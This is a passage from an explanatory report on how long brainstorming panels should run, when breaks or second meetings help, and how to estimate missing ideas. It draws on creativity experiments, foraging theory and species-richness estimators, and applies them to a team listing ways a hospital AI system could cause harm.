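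In the table, the share of puzzles that were highly creative rose from about 14% on the first day to about 46% at the second meeting ten days later. For students who had been paid per puzzle, it rose from 10% to 53%. Some of the increase, and possibly all of it, came from a change in the researchers' request, from as many good puzzles as possible to the single best one. People choose more carefully when they have only one chance, as the business students did when they proposed one idea instead of three.

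Whatever the cause, the second meeting was productive for its length. The researchers had told students that it should add no more than 15 minutes. It yielded about an eighth as many puzzles as the first day but about two-fifths as many highly creative ones. Only ten of its 240 puzzles repeated one that the same student had designed before.

The reason for the advantage of quantity pay is less clear. Kachelmeier and colleagues found that it was mediated by puzzles of middling quality. Students who had produced more puzzles scoring between 4 and 6 on the first day tended to produce more highly creative ones later, while the number of poor puzzles made no difference. The students paid per puzzle also reported thinking about rebus puzzles somewhat more in the meantime, but this could be due to chance, and time spent thinking didn't predict how many good puzzles a person designed. This is slight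 evidence against the idea that the break helped because students kept the problem in mind, though people are bound to remember stray thoughts from ten days poorly. Students who were used to turning out puzzles quickly may simply have been readier to do a few more.

The experiment is relevant to reconvening a panel mainly because the students returned to the same task, as a team would return to the question of how one AI system could cause harm. But there are practically endless words and phrases to use in a rebus, while a particular hospital system can fail in only a limited number of important ways. A panel is therefore more likely than the students to find at its second meeting that the best entries are already on the list.

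The experiment also excluded what may be the best reason to meet again, which is that members can gather information between sessions. Kachelmeier and colleagues kept the second request secret partly so that nobody could look up puzzles online or collect them from friends. In threat discovery, that outside help is desirable. A member who spends the week between sessions asking a pharmacist how urgent orders really get through may return with a route that incubation alone would not have produced. The experiments don't show how much such enquiries add.

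### Practice over many days

Brucks and Huang (2020), in *Does Practice Make Perfect?*, had people do creative tasks every day for about two weeks. Kiger (2020) describes the experiments for Stanford's business school in *Practice Does Not Necessarily Make Perfect When It Comes to Creativity*. In one, some of the 413 participants spent a few minutes each morning for 12 days thinking of names for new products. They averaged 5.7 unique names a session, and the number hardly changed over the 12 days, but judges rated the names as significantly less novel on the last day than on the first.

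The relevance of this to a return session depends on whether people named the same product each day, which Kiger's account doesn't make clear. If they did, novelty may have fallen because the good names had run out. But then one would expect the number of unique names to fall too, and it held steady. It seems more likely that the products changed and that people were practising a type of task, not returning to a problem. In that case the decline doesn't count against reconvening a panel once. It would be more relevant to a company that ran weekly threat-discovery sessions with the same people on different systems.

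Brucks and Huang attribute the decline to routine. With practice, people became faster at following their usual lines of thought and less likely to try others. In a 14-day experiment, participants felt that the task was getting easier while they were producing fewer good ideas. Within a session, people mistake difficulty for a sign that they have nothing left. Over a series of sessions, they seem to mistake ease for a sign that they are doing well. A standing panel whose meetings feel increasingly smooth may therefore be producing fewer good ideas.

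Brucks suggests adding constraints, such as asking for product names with a number in them. In other research, people given constraints have kept producing novel ideas. When the topic is threats, a chair could ask one week for routes that involve no technical fault and another week for routes that begin with a customer's mistake. New members would presumably help too, but the experiments did not test that.

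### When a break is worth its time

For a break within a session, the chair can work out how much it would have to achieve. If *T* minutes remain and the break takes *b* of them, then at a steady pace the team must afterwards work at least

*T* / (*T* − *b*)

times as fast as it would have without the break. The team in the opening example has 70 minutes left. A ten-minute break leaves 60, so the pace must rise by about 17%. With only 20 minutes left, the same break would have to double it.

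Because pace usually falls during a session, a break in effect removes the last and least productive minutes, so it loses fewer ideas than it would at a steady pace. If the team's pace would otherwise halve every half hour, a ten-minute break with 70 minutes left needs to raise output in the remaining working time by only about 7% to make up for the lost time. With 20 minutes left, the break needs to raise it by about 80%.

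The 19% gain implied by Liu and colleagues' average would be enough to justify a break in the longer case under either assumption, and the more cautious 11% would be enough if the pace is falling. Neither would be nearly enough with 20 minutes left. These percentages come from individuals who listed uses for objects, so they are only a rough guide to what six specialists would do. Still, a break seems more useful in the middle of a long session than near the end. A team with 20 minutes left and no new ideas would do better to switch to another question, or to go home and hold a short second meeting later.

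Of the factors these researchers measured, fixation most affects whether a break helps. When new ideas keep falling into the same category, a break or a change of subject has a good chance of working better than continuing. When the team is still producing varied ideas at a decent rate, a break mostly interrupts it. Tiredness after an hour or more is also a sensible reason to stop for coffee, though the experiments were too short to test this. Breslin's results don't suggest that members should spend the break apart in silence.

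A second meeting on another day loses no working minutes, but six people have to find a time and remember where they were. It is easiest to justify when members can learn something in between, and it can be short. The chair could close the first meeting by giving each member one thing to find out about the system, and open the second by having everyone write down their best new route before looking at the old list. A few people may repeat themselves, but the rebus experiment suggests this would be rare, and striking out a duplicate takes seconds.

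## Experiments on groups: when they stop and what they say first

People who brainstorm aloud together usually produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working separately. Researchers test this by comparing a talking group with a nominal group, whose members work alone before the researchers pool their ideas. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Toward the Solution of a Riddle* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments, and the nominal groups did better in 18 of them. In a later comparison, reported in *Productivity is not enough* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006), the nominal groups' ideas were also more original.

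The main cause of the loss is production blocking, where members have to take turns to speak. Diehl and Stroebe note that groups often run out of ideas well before their time is up, so a shortage of speaking time can't explain the whole loss. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx suspected that waiting interferes with thinking. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, they tested this by imposing delays on people who worked alone at computers. According to a later review, *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* (2010), blocking does interfere with thinking. Someone trying to remember a point about late deliveries until a colleague finishes speaking can't easily think of the next one.

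### Groups that set their own finishing time

Brainstorming experiments normally give every group the same fixed time. In *Persistence of brainstorming groups*, Nijstad and colleagues (1999) instead let individuals, pairs, groups of four and groups of six decide when to stop. Each extra member prolonged the session by about the same amount. Because larger groups worked longer, they recovered much of the usual productivity loss. The same happened in a second experiment, but only when the groups were under no time pressure.

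In *Persistence in brainstorming*, Nijstad, van Vianen and colleagues (2004) compared talking trios of students with nominal trios, again without a time limit. The talking trios continued for longer, which made up for their productivity loss. Henningsen and Henningsen (2022) therefore describe the nominal groups' advantage in total ideas as short-lived.

That is true of the total number of ideas but not of the time spent. Suppose six people working alone each stop after ten minutes and pool 60 different ideas. Another six talk together and produce three ideas a minute for 20 minutes, so they also finish with 60. The talking group has used 120 minutes of its members' time, twice as much as the others. A chair who lets a discussion run until it dies down may get a reasonably long list but few ideas for the time its members put in.

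Larger groups might also last longer if they end only when everybody agrees to stop. Such a group lasts as long as its most persistent member wants, and a group of six is more likely than a pair to contain someone very persistent. Suppose individual stopping times follow a bell curve. The most persistent of two people then stops on average 0.56 standard deviations later than a typical individual, the most persistent of four 1.03 later, and the most persistent of six 1.27 later. On this account, each extra member should add less time than the one before, whereas the 1999 experiment found a straight line. But with only four group sizes, a slight curve is hard to tell from a straight line, so waiting for the most persistent member may still explain part of the result.

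### Running out and being satisfied

In their 1999 paper, Nijstad and colleagues considered three rules that people might follow without being told to: stop when they are satisfied with what they have done, when they no longer enjoy the task, or when they expect too little from further effort. Enjoyment seems to matter little, since groups lasted no longer on topics they found more enjoyable. Satisfaction is also a poor explanation, because if people were aiming for a certain number of ideas, larger groups would presumably reach it sooner and stop first. The researchers concluded that people stop when the expected return on effort falls below some cut-off.

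The 2004 experiment assigned participants a stopping rule instead of inferring one. Half were told to continue until they ran out of ideas, and half until they were satisfied with their performance. Talking trios persisted longer than nominal trios under both instructions. All-male groups persisted longer when told to continue until they ran out of ideas, whereas all-female groups persisted longer when told to continue until they were satisfied.

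Nijstad, van Vianen and colleagues had predicted this pattern and suggest that it reflects how men and women evaluate themselves. On this account, people who judge their own work harshly take a long time to become satisfied but are quick to conclude that they have nothing more to offer, while confident people do the reverse. The participants were college students in the 1990s, so the difference between the sexes may not hold for a panel of specialists today. The dependence on self-evaluation probably does hold, which is a problem for a chair because, under either instruction, the finishing time depends partly on how highly the members think of themselves.

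### Failed attempts as a signal to stop

*How the group affects the mind* (2006) sets out a model, called search for ideas in associative memory, that suggests how people might tell that the return on effort has fallen. A person first uses the question, and whatever came to mind last, to activate some piece of knowledge, such as how a hospital reorders drugs. The person then tries to produce ideas from that knowledge and searches memory again when it yields no more. In this model, an attempt that produces nothing is a failure, and failures help determine how long people persist.

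A simple version of the rule would be to stop after five failed attempts in a row. When half of all attempts succeed, the chance that the next five all fail is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. When only one in five succeeds, the chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The rule therefore seldom ends a search that is going well and soon ends one that isn't, and people can follow it without timing the search or predicting how it will go. However, it doesn't adjust for the value of an idea. Someone looking for a rare but catastrophic failure should tolerate more unsuccessful attempts than someone naming a product, but both will stop at the same point if they follow a habit learned on ordinary problems.

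People in a group undercount their failures to come up with ideas, because somebody else is usually speaking when they can't think of anything, whereas a person working alone faces an empty page. *Why do we still believe in group brainstorming?* (Jarrett, 2006) describes two studies of this by Nijstad and colleagues. They asked hundreds of students, alone or in groups of various sizes, for ways to boost tourism to Utrecht. The students in groups were more satisfied with their performance and reported fewer failures to come up with ideas. In the second study, when members of a group had to think about different projects, their satisfaction and sense of failure resembled those of students who worked alone.

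The researchers' explanation is that a group creates a sense of continuous activity, so members feel productive even while they contribute nothing. The second study supports this, because a remark about a colleague's project doesn't feel like progress on one's own project. It would also fit another explanation Jarrett mentions, that people later mistake other members' ideas for their own, because that mistake is much harder to make when the ideas concern a different project. Both studies measured what students reported about their failures, not when they chose to stop, so the claim that hidden failures prolong a session combines results from separate experiments.

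A group might also have good reasons to continue. *How the group affects the mind* reports that other people's ideas help to activate relevant knowledge, so members of a talking group may fail less often as well as notice fewer of their failures. Lucas and Nordgren found that people working alone tend to expect too few further ideas, and a conversation that hides some of their failures could correct that pessimism or just as easily overcorrect it. For a threat team discussing one system, the liveliness of the conversation is therefore weak evidence for either continuing or stopping. The chair would learn more by having each member write down how many new routes they added in the last ten minutes. If five of the six write "none" and the sixth has been talking throughout, the panel has effectively finished, even though the conversation is continuing.

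### Ideas shared after silent preparation

The students in these experiments had not thought about the problem beforehand. In many companies, people think about a problem alone before they discuss it, and Ahn, Van Swol and colleagues tested the effect of this in *Innovative ideas desire earlier communication* (2023). The full figures are in an earlier version of the paper, included in Ahn's dissertation, *A Systems Model of Ideation* (2022).

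The researchers put 231 undergraduates at an American university into groups of three and asked them to invent the most awesome backpack in the world for students like themselves. Each student spent six minutes alone, writing one idea per sticky note. Each group then met for 12 minutes with a facilitator. Students shared an idea by explaining it briefly and handing the note to the facilitator, who put it on a whiteboard. The facilitator also reminded everyone to keep thinking of new ideas while they listened.

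Raters scored each idea from 1 to 4 for originality, feasibility and usefulness, and the researchers counted a 3 or 4 as good. The recordings of 22 groups were deleted because the server was full, so the analysis of timing covers 55 groups, or 165 students.

| Minutes of the meeting | Ideas per person | Good on originality | Good on all three criteria | Share good on originality | Share good on all three | New categories per group |
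|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 5.89 | 3.52 | 2.11 | 60% | 35% | 10.62 |
| 4–6 | 4.47 | 2.38 | 1.28 | 54% | 29% | 2.65 |
| 7–9 | 2.65 | 1.37 | 0.65 | 51% | 26% | 0.96 |
| 10–12 | 2.14 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 46% | 24% | 1.10 |

(The shares are averages of each person's own share, so they differ slightly from what the counts would give.)

Students shared fewer ideas as the meeting went on. The proportion of ideas that were original also fell, which is the opposite of the serial order effect. The number of ideas that were good on all three criteria dropped by 80% between the first three minutes and the last three. A six-minute meeting would have kept about three-quarters of the ideas that met all three criteria.

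The counts also cover feasibility and usefulness, which experiments with bricks leave out. About 60% of the original ideas from the first three minutes were also feasible and useful, compared with about 44% of those from the last three. There were also fewer original ideas late in the meeting. A backpack is very different from a hospital system, but these counts measure several criteria at once in a real meeting, and they don't support holding long ones.

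Ahn and colleagues suggest that a longer meeting might still be worthwhile for variety, because groups were still adding about one new category of idea in the final three minutes. That may be true, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The dissertation counts a test with *p* = 0.87 as support for the prediction that this number would stay above one, which such a result can't establish. The coding scheme also had only 21 categories. Groups had used half of them after three minutes and about 15 by the end, so new categories had to become less frequent regardless of what the students were thinking.

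One change to the instructions did help. Some groups heard, before the usual brainstorming rules, that the most important rule was to stay focused on the topic. Their members averaged 10.2 original ideas each over the whole session, against 8.1 in the other groups. Within the meeting, the gain appeared only in the first three minutes. The top three ideas these groups chose were no better than the other groups'.

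In another part of the same experiment, students who worked alone throughout produced more ideas of good overall quality, 8.2 each against 6.7 for those who met. The meetings seem to have been more useful for choosing ideas than for producing them. Students who had met picked more useful ideas than those who had not, and groups made better choices together than their members made individually.

### Impression management or a list read aloud

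Ahn and colleagues explain the early peak by impression management. People want to look capable in front of their peers, and a meeting where criticism is forbidden gives them a rare chance to do so. They can still tell from others' faces how an idea is received, so they start with the idea they think is best. The dissertation adds that good ideas may be easier to remember, so they come out first even if nobody is trying to impress.

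This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment didn't measure whether anyone wanted to impress. A simpler explanation accounts for many of the same findings. The students had a pile of notes in front of them and probably spent the first few minutes reading them out.

In the first three minutes, a group shared nearly 18 ideas, or one every ten seconds, which suggests that students were reading from their notes rather than thinking of new ideas. Raters scored 3,570 ideas across both phases of the session, about 15.5 per student. In the meetings alone, the students whose recordings survived shared 15.2 each. The two samples differ a little, but the figures could hardly be so close unless the ideas shared in meetings included most of those written beforehand. So the number of ideas fell mainly because students were running out of notes to read.

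The fall in quality needs a further explanation, and sorting the notes best first would provide one. People can sort for their own convenience, without thinking about their reputation. But they are not very good at it. Students' ratings of their own creativity agree only loosely with judges' ratings, and *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* reports that people choosing among ideas prefer feasible ones to original ones. Their sorting would therefore produce at most a mild decline in originality, which is roughly what the table shows, from 60% to 46%.

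The students may not have sorted their ideas at all. The ideas they improvised late in the meeting, while listening to two other people, may have been worse than the ones they had written in silence. Or they may have read their notes from the top of the pile, starting with the last one written. If later ideas are more original, that alone would reverse the usual order, putting the more original ideas first.

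The design can't separate these possibilities. Researchers could do so by marking each note with the time it was written and having some groups hand in their notes anonymously. If the best ideas still came first when nobody could take the credit, impression management would be a less likely explanation. No group met without preparing, so the contrast with the ordinary serial order effect depends on other researchers' experiments with other tasks. The counts also leave out the ideas that students picked at the end as their best. The true decline was steeper than the table shows if most of those ideas came early, and gentler if most came late.

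### Prepared and unprepared panels

Whichever explanation is right, these results don't contradict the serial order effect, because that effect concerns the order in which people produce ideas, and Ahn and colleagues measured the order in which people share them. A pharmacist preparing for the threat-discovery session might write down seven familiar ordering errors and then an eighth idea, the cancelled delivery of a drug with no substitute. If she mentions the eighth first in the meeting, her ideas will get less original as she speaks, even though they became more original as she wrote.

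For a panel that has prepared in writing, Ahn and colleagues recommend a reasonably brief meeting and close attention to what people say early in it. A brief meeting is enough for reading out ideas, but that is no reason to shorten the preparation, when members produce the ideas and would miss the less obvious ones if they stopped early. The advice to focus on early remarks is harder to justify, because a chair who has the written lists need not rely on the order in which people speak. Members could hand in their complete lists beforehand, so that odd ideas they are too embarrassed to mention aren't lost. Somebody could then merge the duplicates and put the combined list on the wall.

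This would also fix any stop rule that depends on the pace of new ideas. If prepared members read out their notes, the pace will start very high and drop within minutes, and a chair could easily mistake the end of the reading for the end of the panel's ideas. The count should start only once the lists are on the wall, and should include only routes that appear on none of them. The pace will look disappointing from the start, but it will measure the ideas the meeting itself adds.

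A panel that has not prepared thinks of ideas and shares them at the same time, so its early contributions are likely to be obvious and there is less reason to look for the best routes among them. Its members also have to wait their turns, and the experiments that Fradera describes showed that hearing the first few suggestions can narrow what people think of next. Such a panel can still prepare partway through the session. In research by Daan Stam with more than 200 participants, reported by the Rotterdam School of Management (2014), groups that briefly paused their debate to generate ideas individually had more ideas, and more varied ones, than groups that talked without interruption. Unlike a coffee break, this kind of pause keeps the members working. The team that has slowed down after fifty minutes could try it at once, with ten minutes of silent writing about routes that are not yet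 on the list. If the members write almost nothing, they have probably run short of ideas, but if they write a lot, the conversation was holding them back.

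## Mathematical models of when to stop

A chair can use ten minutes of silent writing to see how fast new routes are arriving. Deciding whether that is fast enough to keep six people in the room also requires knowing what they would produce elsewhere in the same time and what a route is worth. The chair can compare these quantities on one scale using simple mathematics, much of it from ecology.

### The yield of each ten minutes

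The yield of any ten minutes is the number of ideas multiplied by the chance that each is new to the list and of the wanted kind. The chair must first decide which kind is wanted. In *On the Measurement of Ideation Quality*, Reinig, Briggs and Nunamaker (2007) examined four common ways of scoring a session: the number of ideas, the sum of their quality scores, their average quality and the number of good ideas. Only the number of good ideas corresponds to yield. A team can raise the sum by adding mediocre ideas, or raise the average by leaving them out, without finding another good idea.

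The figures below are invented, but they follow the general shape of the laboratory curves. The pace of ideas drops quickly, while the share of unusual ideas rises and then levels off.

| Minutes | Ideas | Share new and unusual | Expected unusual ideas | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 20 | 5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 10% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 21–30 | 6 | 15% | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 31–40 | 4 | 18% | 0.72 | 3.62 |
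| 41–50 | 3 | 20% | 0.6 | 4.22 |
| 51–60 | 2 | 20% | 0.4 | 4.62 |

The chance that an idea is unusual quadruples over the hour, but the rate of new ideas falls by nine-tenths, so the rate of unusual ideas never rises above its starting level. Still, a team that stopped at 30 minutes would lose 1.72 of the 4.62 unusual ideas, or 37%. The team might not notice the loss, because it would already have 36 of the 45 ideas and its list would look nearly complete.

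The last ten minutes would also feel like a waste to most teams, because with two ideas that each have a 20% chance of being unusual, a team would get nothing unusual 64% of the time. An expected 0.4 unusual ideas may still be worth the ten minutes, depending on what else the team could do with them.

### Handing the question to a fresh team

Suppose the company could give the same question to a fresh team of the same size. The new team's first ten minutes would produce 1.0 unusual ideas, but half would already be on the first team's list, leaving 0.5. That is more than the first team produces in its sixth ten-minute block (0.4) but fewer than in its fifth (0.6), so the first team should work for 50 minutes and then hand over.

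The best time to hand over depends on how much the two lists overlap and how long the fresh team's briefing takes. If only a quarter of the fresh team's unusual ideas were already listed, its first ten minutes would add 0.75 ideas, and the handover should come after 30 minutes. If the fresh team needed ten minutes to learn how the hospital system works, its first 20 minutes would add only 0.5 ideas, or 0.25 per ten minutes, and it would be better to let the first team work a sixth block. But a team has to be briefed only once, so the longer the fresh team works, the less the briefing lowers its average.

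### The marginal value theorem

In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out when an animal should leave one patch of food, such as a bush with berries, for the next. Hills, Jones and Todd (2012), in *Optimal Foraging in Semantic Memory*, give the average rate at which the animal gains food as

*R* = *g*(*t*) / (*t* + *s*),

where *g*(*t*) is the food it has gained after *t* minutes in a patch and *s* is the time it takes to travel between patches. As long as the next minute in the patch adds more than *R*, staying raises the average. Once the next minute adds less than *R*, staying lowers it. The animal should therefore leave when its rate of gain in the patch has dropped to its average rate over the whole trip, travel included. This is the marginal value theorem.

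For a threat team, the patches are questions such as ordering, billing and patient records. The travel time is the set-up time the team needs to close one question and understand the next. If every question followed the invented figures above and none of the answers overlapped, the best time to move on would depend on the set-up time as follows.

| Set-up time for each question | Best time to leave it | Unusual ideas per ten minutes, set-up included |
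|---|---|---|
| None | 10 or 20 minutes | 1.00 |
| 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.83 |
| 15 minutes | 40 minutes | 0.66 |
| 30 minutes | 50 minutes | 0.53 |

With 15 minutes of set-up, for example, the team averages 0.66 unusual ideas per ten minutes. The fourth block on a question yields 0.72, which is above that average, but the fifth yields only 0.6. Longer set-up delays the switch because it reduces the rate of unusual ideas the team can expect from a new question. A chair who sends out a page of background on billing the day before can therefore move on from ordering sooner and still get more unusual ideas.

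The theorem assumes that there are more questions than the team has time for. A team with two hours and only two questions would gain nothing by leaving each after 20 minutes, unless it had other useful work for the remaining time. The theorem also assumes that the team knows roughly what an untried question will yield, which a chair can only guess from the questions the team has already worked on.

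### Foraging in memory

Hills and colleagues tested whether people search their memories in this way. They gave 141 students at Indiana University three minutes to type as many animal names as they could, and the students averaged 37. They then used a published scheme of 22 categories, such as pets and water animals, to identify where one cluster of names ended and the next began.

The gaps between names grew longer as a student used up a cluster, but on average they exceeded that student's overall average gap only at the jump to a new cluster. For 132 of the 141 students, the last gap before a jump did not differ detectably from the overall average, and the other nine jumped while names were still coming faster than average. This matches the theorem's stopping rule, but with only three minutes of data per person, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

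Students who departed further from the rule recalled fewer animals, about five fewer for each second of difference between the two gaps. Part of this relationship may arise because the same proportional error takes up more seconds for someone who recalls animals more slowly. Someone who names 20 animals in three minutes averages nine seconds per animal, while someone who names 45 averages four.

The clusters also have a simpler explanation. *Random walks on semantic networks can resemble optimal foraging* reports similar behaviour in a program that moves at random through a network of associated words. The program never decides to leave a cluster, so the clusters in the students' lists can't show that the students decided to.

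The theorem is useful to a chair however this dispute is settled, because it describes when switching would be most productive, not when people naturally switch. But the dispute does affect whether the chair should leave the timing to the team. If people switch at good times without being told to, the chair can let them move freely between questions. If the good timing in the animal task came from the way animal names are linked in memory, it may not carry over to hospital systems, and using a clock and a tally would be safer.

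### Whether the share of good ideas rises or falls

The most important assumption in the invented example is that the share of wanted ideas rises. Alex Osborn, who devised brainstorming, believed it does. Most later researchers assumed the share stays the same, so twice as many ideas would include twice as many good ones. Reinig and Briggs (2008), in *On The Relationship Between Idea-Quantity and Idea-Quality During Ideation*, argued that it falls, because people get stuck in one line of thought and because some problems have a limited number of good solutions.

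They tested this with 14 groups of five business students. The students first read about a business school's troubles, such as overcrowded classrooms, and answered a researcher's questions about them. Each group then spent 40 minutes typing solutions anonymously into networked computers. Two experts scored every idea from 1 to 4 for how fully it would solve the problems and how easy it would be to carry out. A group produced 38 ideas on average, of which only two or three scored a 4.

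In all 14 groups, top-scoring ideas became scarcer as the list grew. The number of good ideas rose roughly with the square root of the total number of ideas. A square-root curve explained 95% of the variation, compared with 87% for a straight line. On such a curve, half the good ideas are in the first quarter of the list. When Reinig and Briggs counted every idea that scored at least 2, the curve and the line fitted about equally well.

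Any one group's curve depends on when two or three ideas happened to come up. Each point also includes all the earlier ones, so the significance tests overstate the evidence. Still, chance is unlikely to explain why all 14 curves bent the same way. The result doesn't contradict the serial order effect, because the experts scored whether ideas would work, not whether they were original. It agrees with the backpack meetings, where the share of good ideas also fell, although those students were partly reading out notes.

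The direction of the trend strongly affects when to stop. The comparison below uses the same 45 ideas, arriving at the same pace, under three assumptions about the trend.

| Share of wanted ideas | Wanted ideas lost by stopping at 30 minutes |
|---|---|
| Rises from 5% to 20%, as in the invented example | 37% |
| Stays the same | 20% |
| Falls, following the square-root curve | 11% |

A team looking for unusual ideas therefore has more reason to keep going than a team looking for workable ones. A threat team wants routes that are new, plausible and severe, and nobody has measured whether the share of such routes rises or falls as a session goes on. The chair could find out with little effort by having someone score the routes afterwards in shuffled order and then checking when the good ones came up.

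In *Bounded Ideation Theory*, Briggs and Reinig (2010) later described the limits that they think make good ideas taper off. People understand the problem only so well, have limited attention and stamina, and may not share the group's goals, and the number of good solutions is itself limited. They expect the total number of good ideas to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly while people are still working out what the problem is, then faster, then slowly again. In their experiment, the reading and questions beforehand would have removed most of the slow start.

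The theory is more useful for diagnosis than for prediction, because each limit calls for a different response. A team that doesn't understand how urgent orders get through needs a pharmacist, and a tired team needs a rest. If the team has already found nearly everything, neither will help much. The slow start also means a chair shouldn't give up on an unfamiliar question after five poor minutes.

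### Estimating what is missing from a list

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest, because they can count only the species they have seen. They base their estimates on how often each species turned up, and ideas can be counted the same way if people write their lists separately.

Suppose each of the six team members writes down 20 threat routes alone, making 120 mentions in all. Merging the duplicates leaves 70 distinct routes. Forty appear on only one list, 15 on two, and 15 on three or more.

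The first estimate is the chance that the next mention will name a new route. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War. *On species richness and rarefaction* gives the estimate as the number of species seen once divided by the number of sightings. Here, 40 routes were mentioned only once in 120 mentions, so the estimate is 40/120, or one third. If one of the 120 mentions were removed at random, there would be a one in three chance that none of the other 119 named its route. The next mention has about the same chance of naming a route that the earlier ones missed.

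A seventh person who wrote another 20 routes would then add about six new ones, slightly below a third of 20 because each new route found leaves fewer to find. This number is useful to compare with how many the original six would add by staying.

The second estimate is the number of routes still missing. Anne Chao's formula, known as Chao1, appears in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* as

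estimated total = *S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂),

where *S* is the number of distinct routes, *f*₁ the number named once and *f*₂ the number named twice. For the team, this gives 70 + 1,600/30, or about 123, so at least 53 routes are missing.

If all routes were equally easy to think of and each came up *m* times on average, then under the standard formula for rare events, the number named twice would be *m*/2 times the number named once, and the number named once would be *m* times the number never named. Here 15 routes were named twice and 40 were named once, so *m*/2 is 0.375, *m* is 0.75, and the number never named is 40/0.75, or about 53. But some routes are harder to think of than others, and the ones people named tend to be the easier ones. An average of 0.75 is therefore too high for the rest, so more than 53 must be missing, which is why Chao1 gives a minimum.

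*Saved in translation?*, which applies the formula to medieval French and Dutch literature, argues that a reliable minimum is more useful than an inaccurate best guess. That suits a threat team, which only needs to know that dozens of routes are missing to conclude that its list is incomplete. But the minimum of 123 is itself an estimate from one set of lists, so the true total could by chance be somewhat lower. A version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives 119.

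### What can spoil the estimates

Both estimates depend heavily on how someone merges duplicates. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains that nearly all the information about missing species comes from the rare ones. In DNA studies, sequencing errors can look like rare species and inflate the estimate, and reworded duplicates on a threat list can inflate it in the same way.

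Suppose ten of the 40 routes named once turn out to be five routes, each worded two ways. The list shrinks only from 70 to 65, but the chance that the next mention is new drops from 33% to 25%, and Chao1's minimum for the total number of routes drops from 123 to 88. Because a few merges can change the estimates this much, it would be wise to have two people merge the duplicates separately and to report both results.

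The estimates also assume that people make their lists independently. In a discussion, people avoid repeating what someone has already said, so nearly every route appears once. If the opening team's 40 entries had come from a discussion without any repeats, the first method would give a 100% chance that the next entry is new, and Chao1 would require dividing by zero. A chair who wants these estimates therefore needs to collect the lists before anyone speaks. But if all six members have just read the same incident report, they will name the same routes, and the pool will look smaller than it is.

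The last assumption is that everyone draws from one fixed pool. Six software engineers might produce lists that overlap almost completely and conclude that little is missing, even though a nurse could add ten more routes in ten minutes. The estimated total is the number of routes that people like these engineers would name if enough of them tried, not the number of ways the system can cause harm.

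### Estimates from overlapping product ideas

Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, applied this kind of reasoning to 1,368 ideas from students on innovation courses, about half of them mid-career professionals. Each student typically submitted five ideas without seeing anyone else's. If there are *T* possible ideas, all equally likely, then *n* submissions should contain about

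*T*(1 − e^(−*n*/*T*))

distinct ones. Kornish and Ulrich counted the distinct ideas in each of five sets and solved for *T*.

| Topic | Ideas submitted | Distinct ideas | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New businesses | 232 | 220 | 2,165 | 1,205–3,704 |
| Web-based products | 249 | 238 | 2,735 | 1,493–4,762 |
| Products for students, 2008 | 290 | 271 | 2,115 | 1,333–3,333 |
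| Products for students, 2009 | 286 | 267 | 2,056 | 1,299–3,226 |
| Classroom technology | 311 | 271 | 1,103 | 806–1,493 |

Even on classroom technology, the narrowest topic, the formula implies that the 312th submission still had a 75% chance of being new. Kornish and Ulrich conclude that companies can collect hundreds of ideas this way with little duplication.

The estimated totals depend on what counts as the same idea, and the published intervals don't include that uncertainty. Kornish and Ulrich treated two ideas as identical if at least 70% of the people who compared them said so. When they lowered the threshold to 50%, the number of distinct classroom ideas fell from 271 to 216. Putting 216 into their formula reduces the estimated total from 1,103 to about 400, far below the published interval.

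The assumption that all ideas are equally likely matters less in their data than for the threat team, whose lists overlap much more. When they replaced it with the frequencies they had observed, the estimates rose by 4% to 10%. For the threat team, with 70 distinct routes from 120 mentions, the formula gives a total of about 100, well below Chao1's minimum of 123. The 15 popular routes account for many of the repeats, which makes the pool look nearly exhausted under the formula, whereas Chao1's estimate does not depend on how often people named those routes.

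Kornish and Ulrich also grouped similar ideas into broad themes and estimated how many themes there were. For classroom technology, the students had found only a quarter of the estimated ideas but 62 of an estimated 69 themes. A threat team could likewise list almost every heading, from ordering failures to billing errors, and still be missing most of the routes under them. A chair who ends the session when no new headings appear would stop much too early.

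Their final result is a reason not to value rarity for its own sake. Other students rated each idea's value, and ideas that resembled many others scored slightly higher in five of ten tests. The more unusual ideas did not reliably score higher in any of the ten. Popular product ideas may do well because they meet a common need, and threats have no exact counterpart to that need.

The people who compared the ideas usually needed 30 to 50 minutes to sort a list of about 75, and in trials they struggled with more than about 85. Merging 120 threat routes would probably take one person an hour or more, which is about as much labour as keeping six people in the room for another ten minutes. The method therefore makes sense for an important system but not for every meeting.

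### One severe route

All these calculations treat every wanted idea as equally valuable. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2009), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, point out that a company developing a product would rather have 20 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 21 good ones, because it will pursue only the best. The quality of the best idea depends on the number of ideas, their average quality and how widely their quality varies. For example, ten ideas that all score 5 out of 10 have the same average as five that score 9 and five that score 1, but the best idea in the second set scores 9 instead of 5.

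A threat team, by contrast, has to deal with every severe route it finds, not just the worst. But harms vary in size far more than ratings of product ideas on a ten-point scale, so a single route can cause more harm than all the others on the list combined.

The last ten minutes of the invented session produce 0.4 unusual ideas and use an hour of work, ten minutes from each of six people. If finding a typical unusual route saves the company two hours of later work, those ten minutes are worth 0.8 hours, less than the hour they use, and the team should stop. But if one unusual route in 50 is severe, and finding it in time is worth 500 hours, the average unusual route is worth about 12 hours and the ten minutes are worth 4.8 hours. Under these assumptions, it would be worth continuing even if only one unusual route in 500 were severe.

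Finding a severe route helps only if somebody recognises it as severe. Girotra and colleagues found that groups were poor at telling which of their ideas were best. If the team recognised only one severe route in four, the block would be worth about 1.8 hours instead of 4.8. That would still justify continuing, but an hour spent assessing the list carefully might be worth more than another ten minutes of adding to it.

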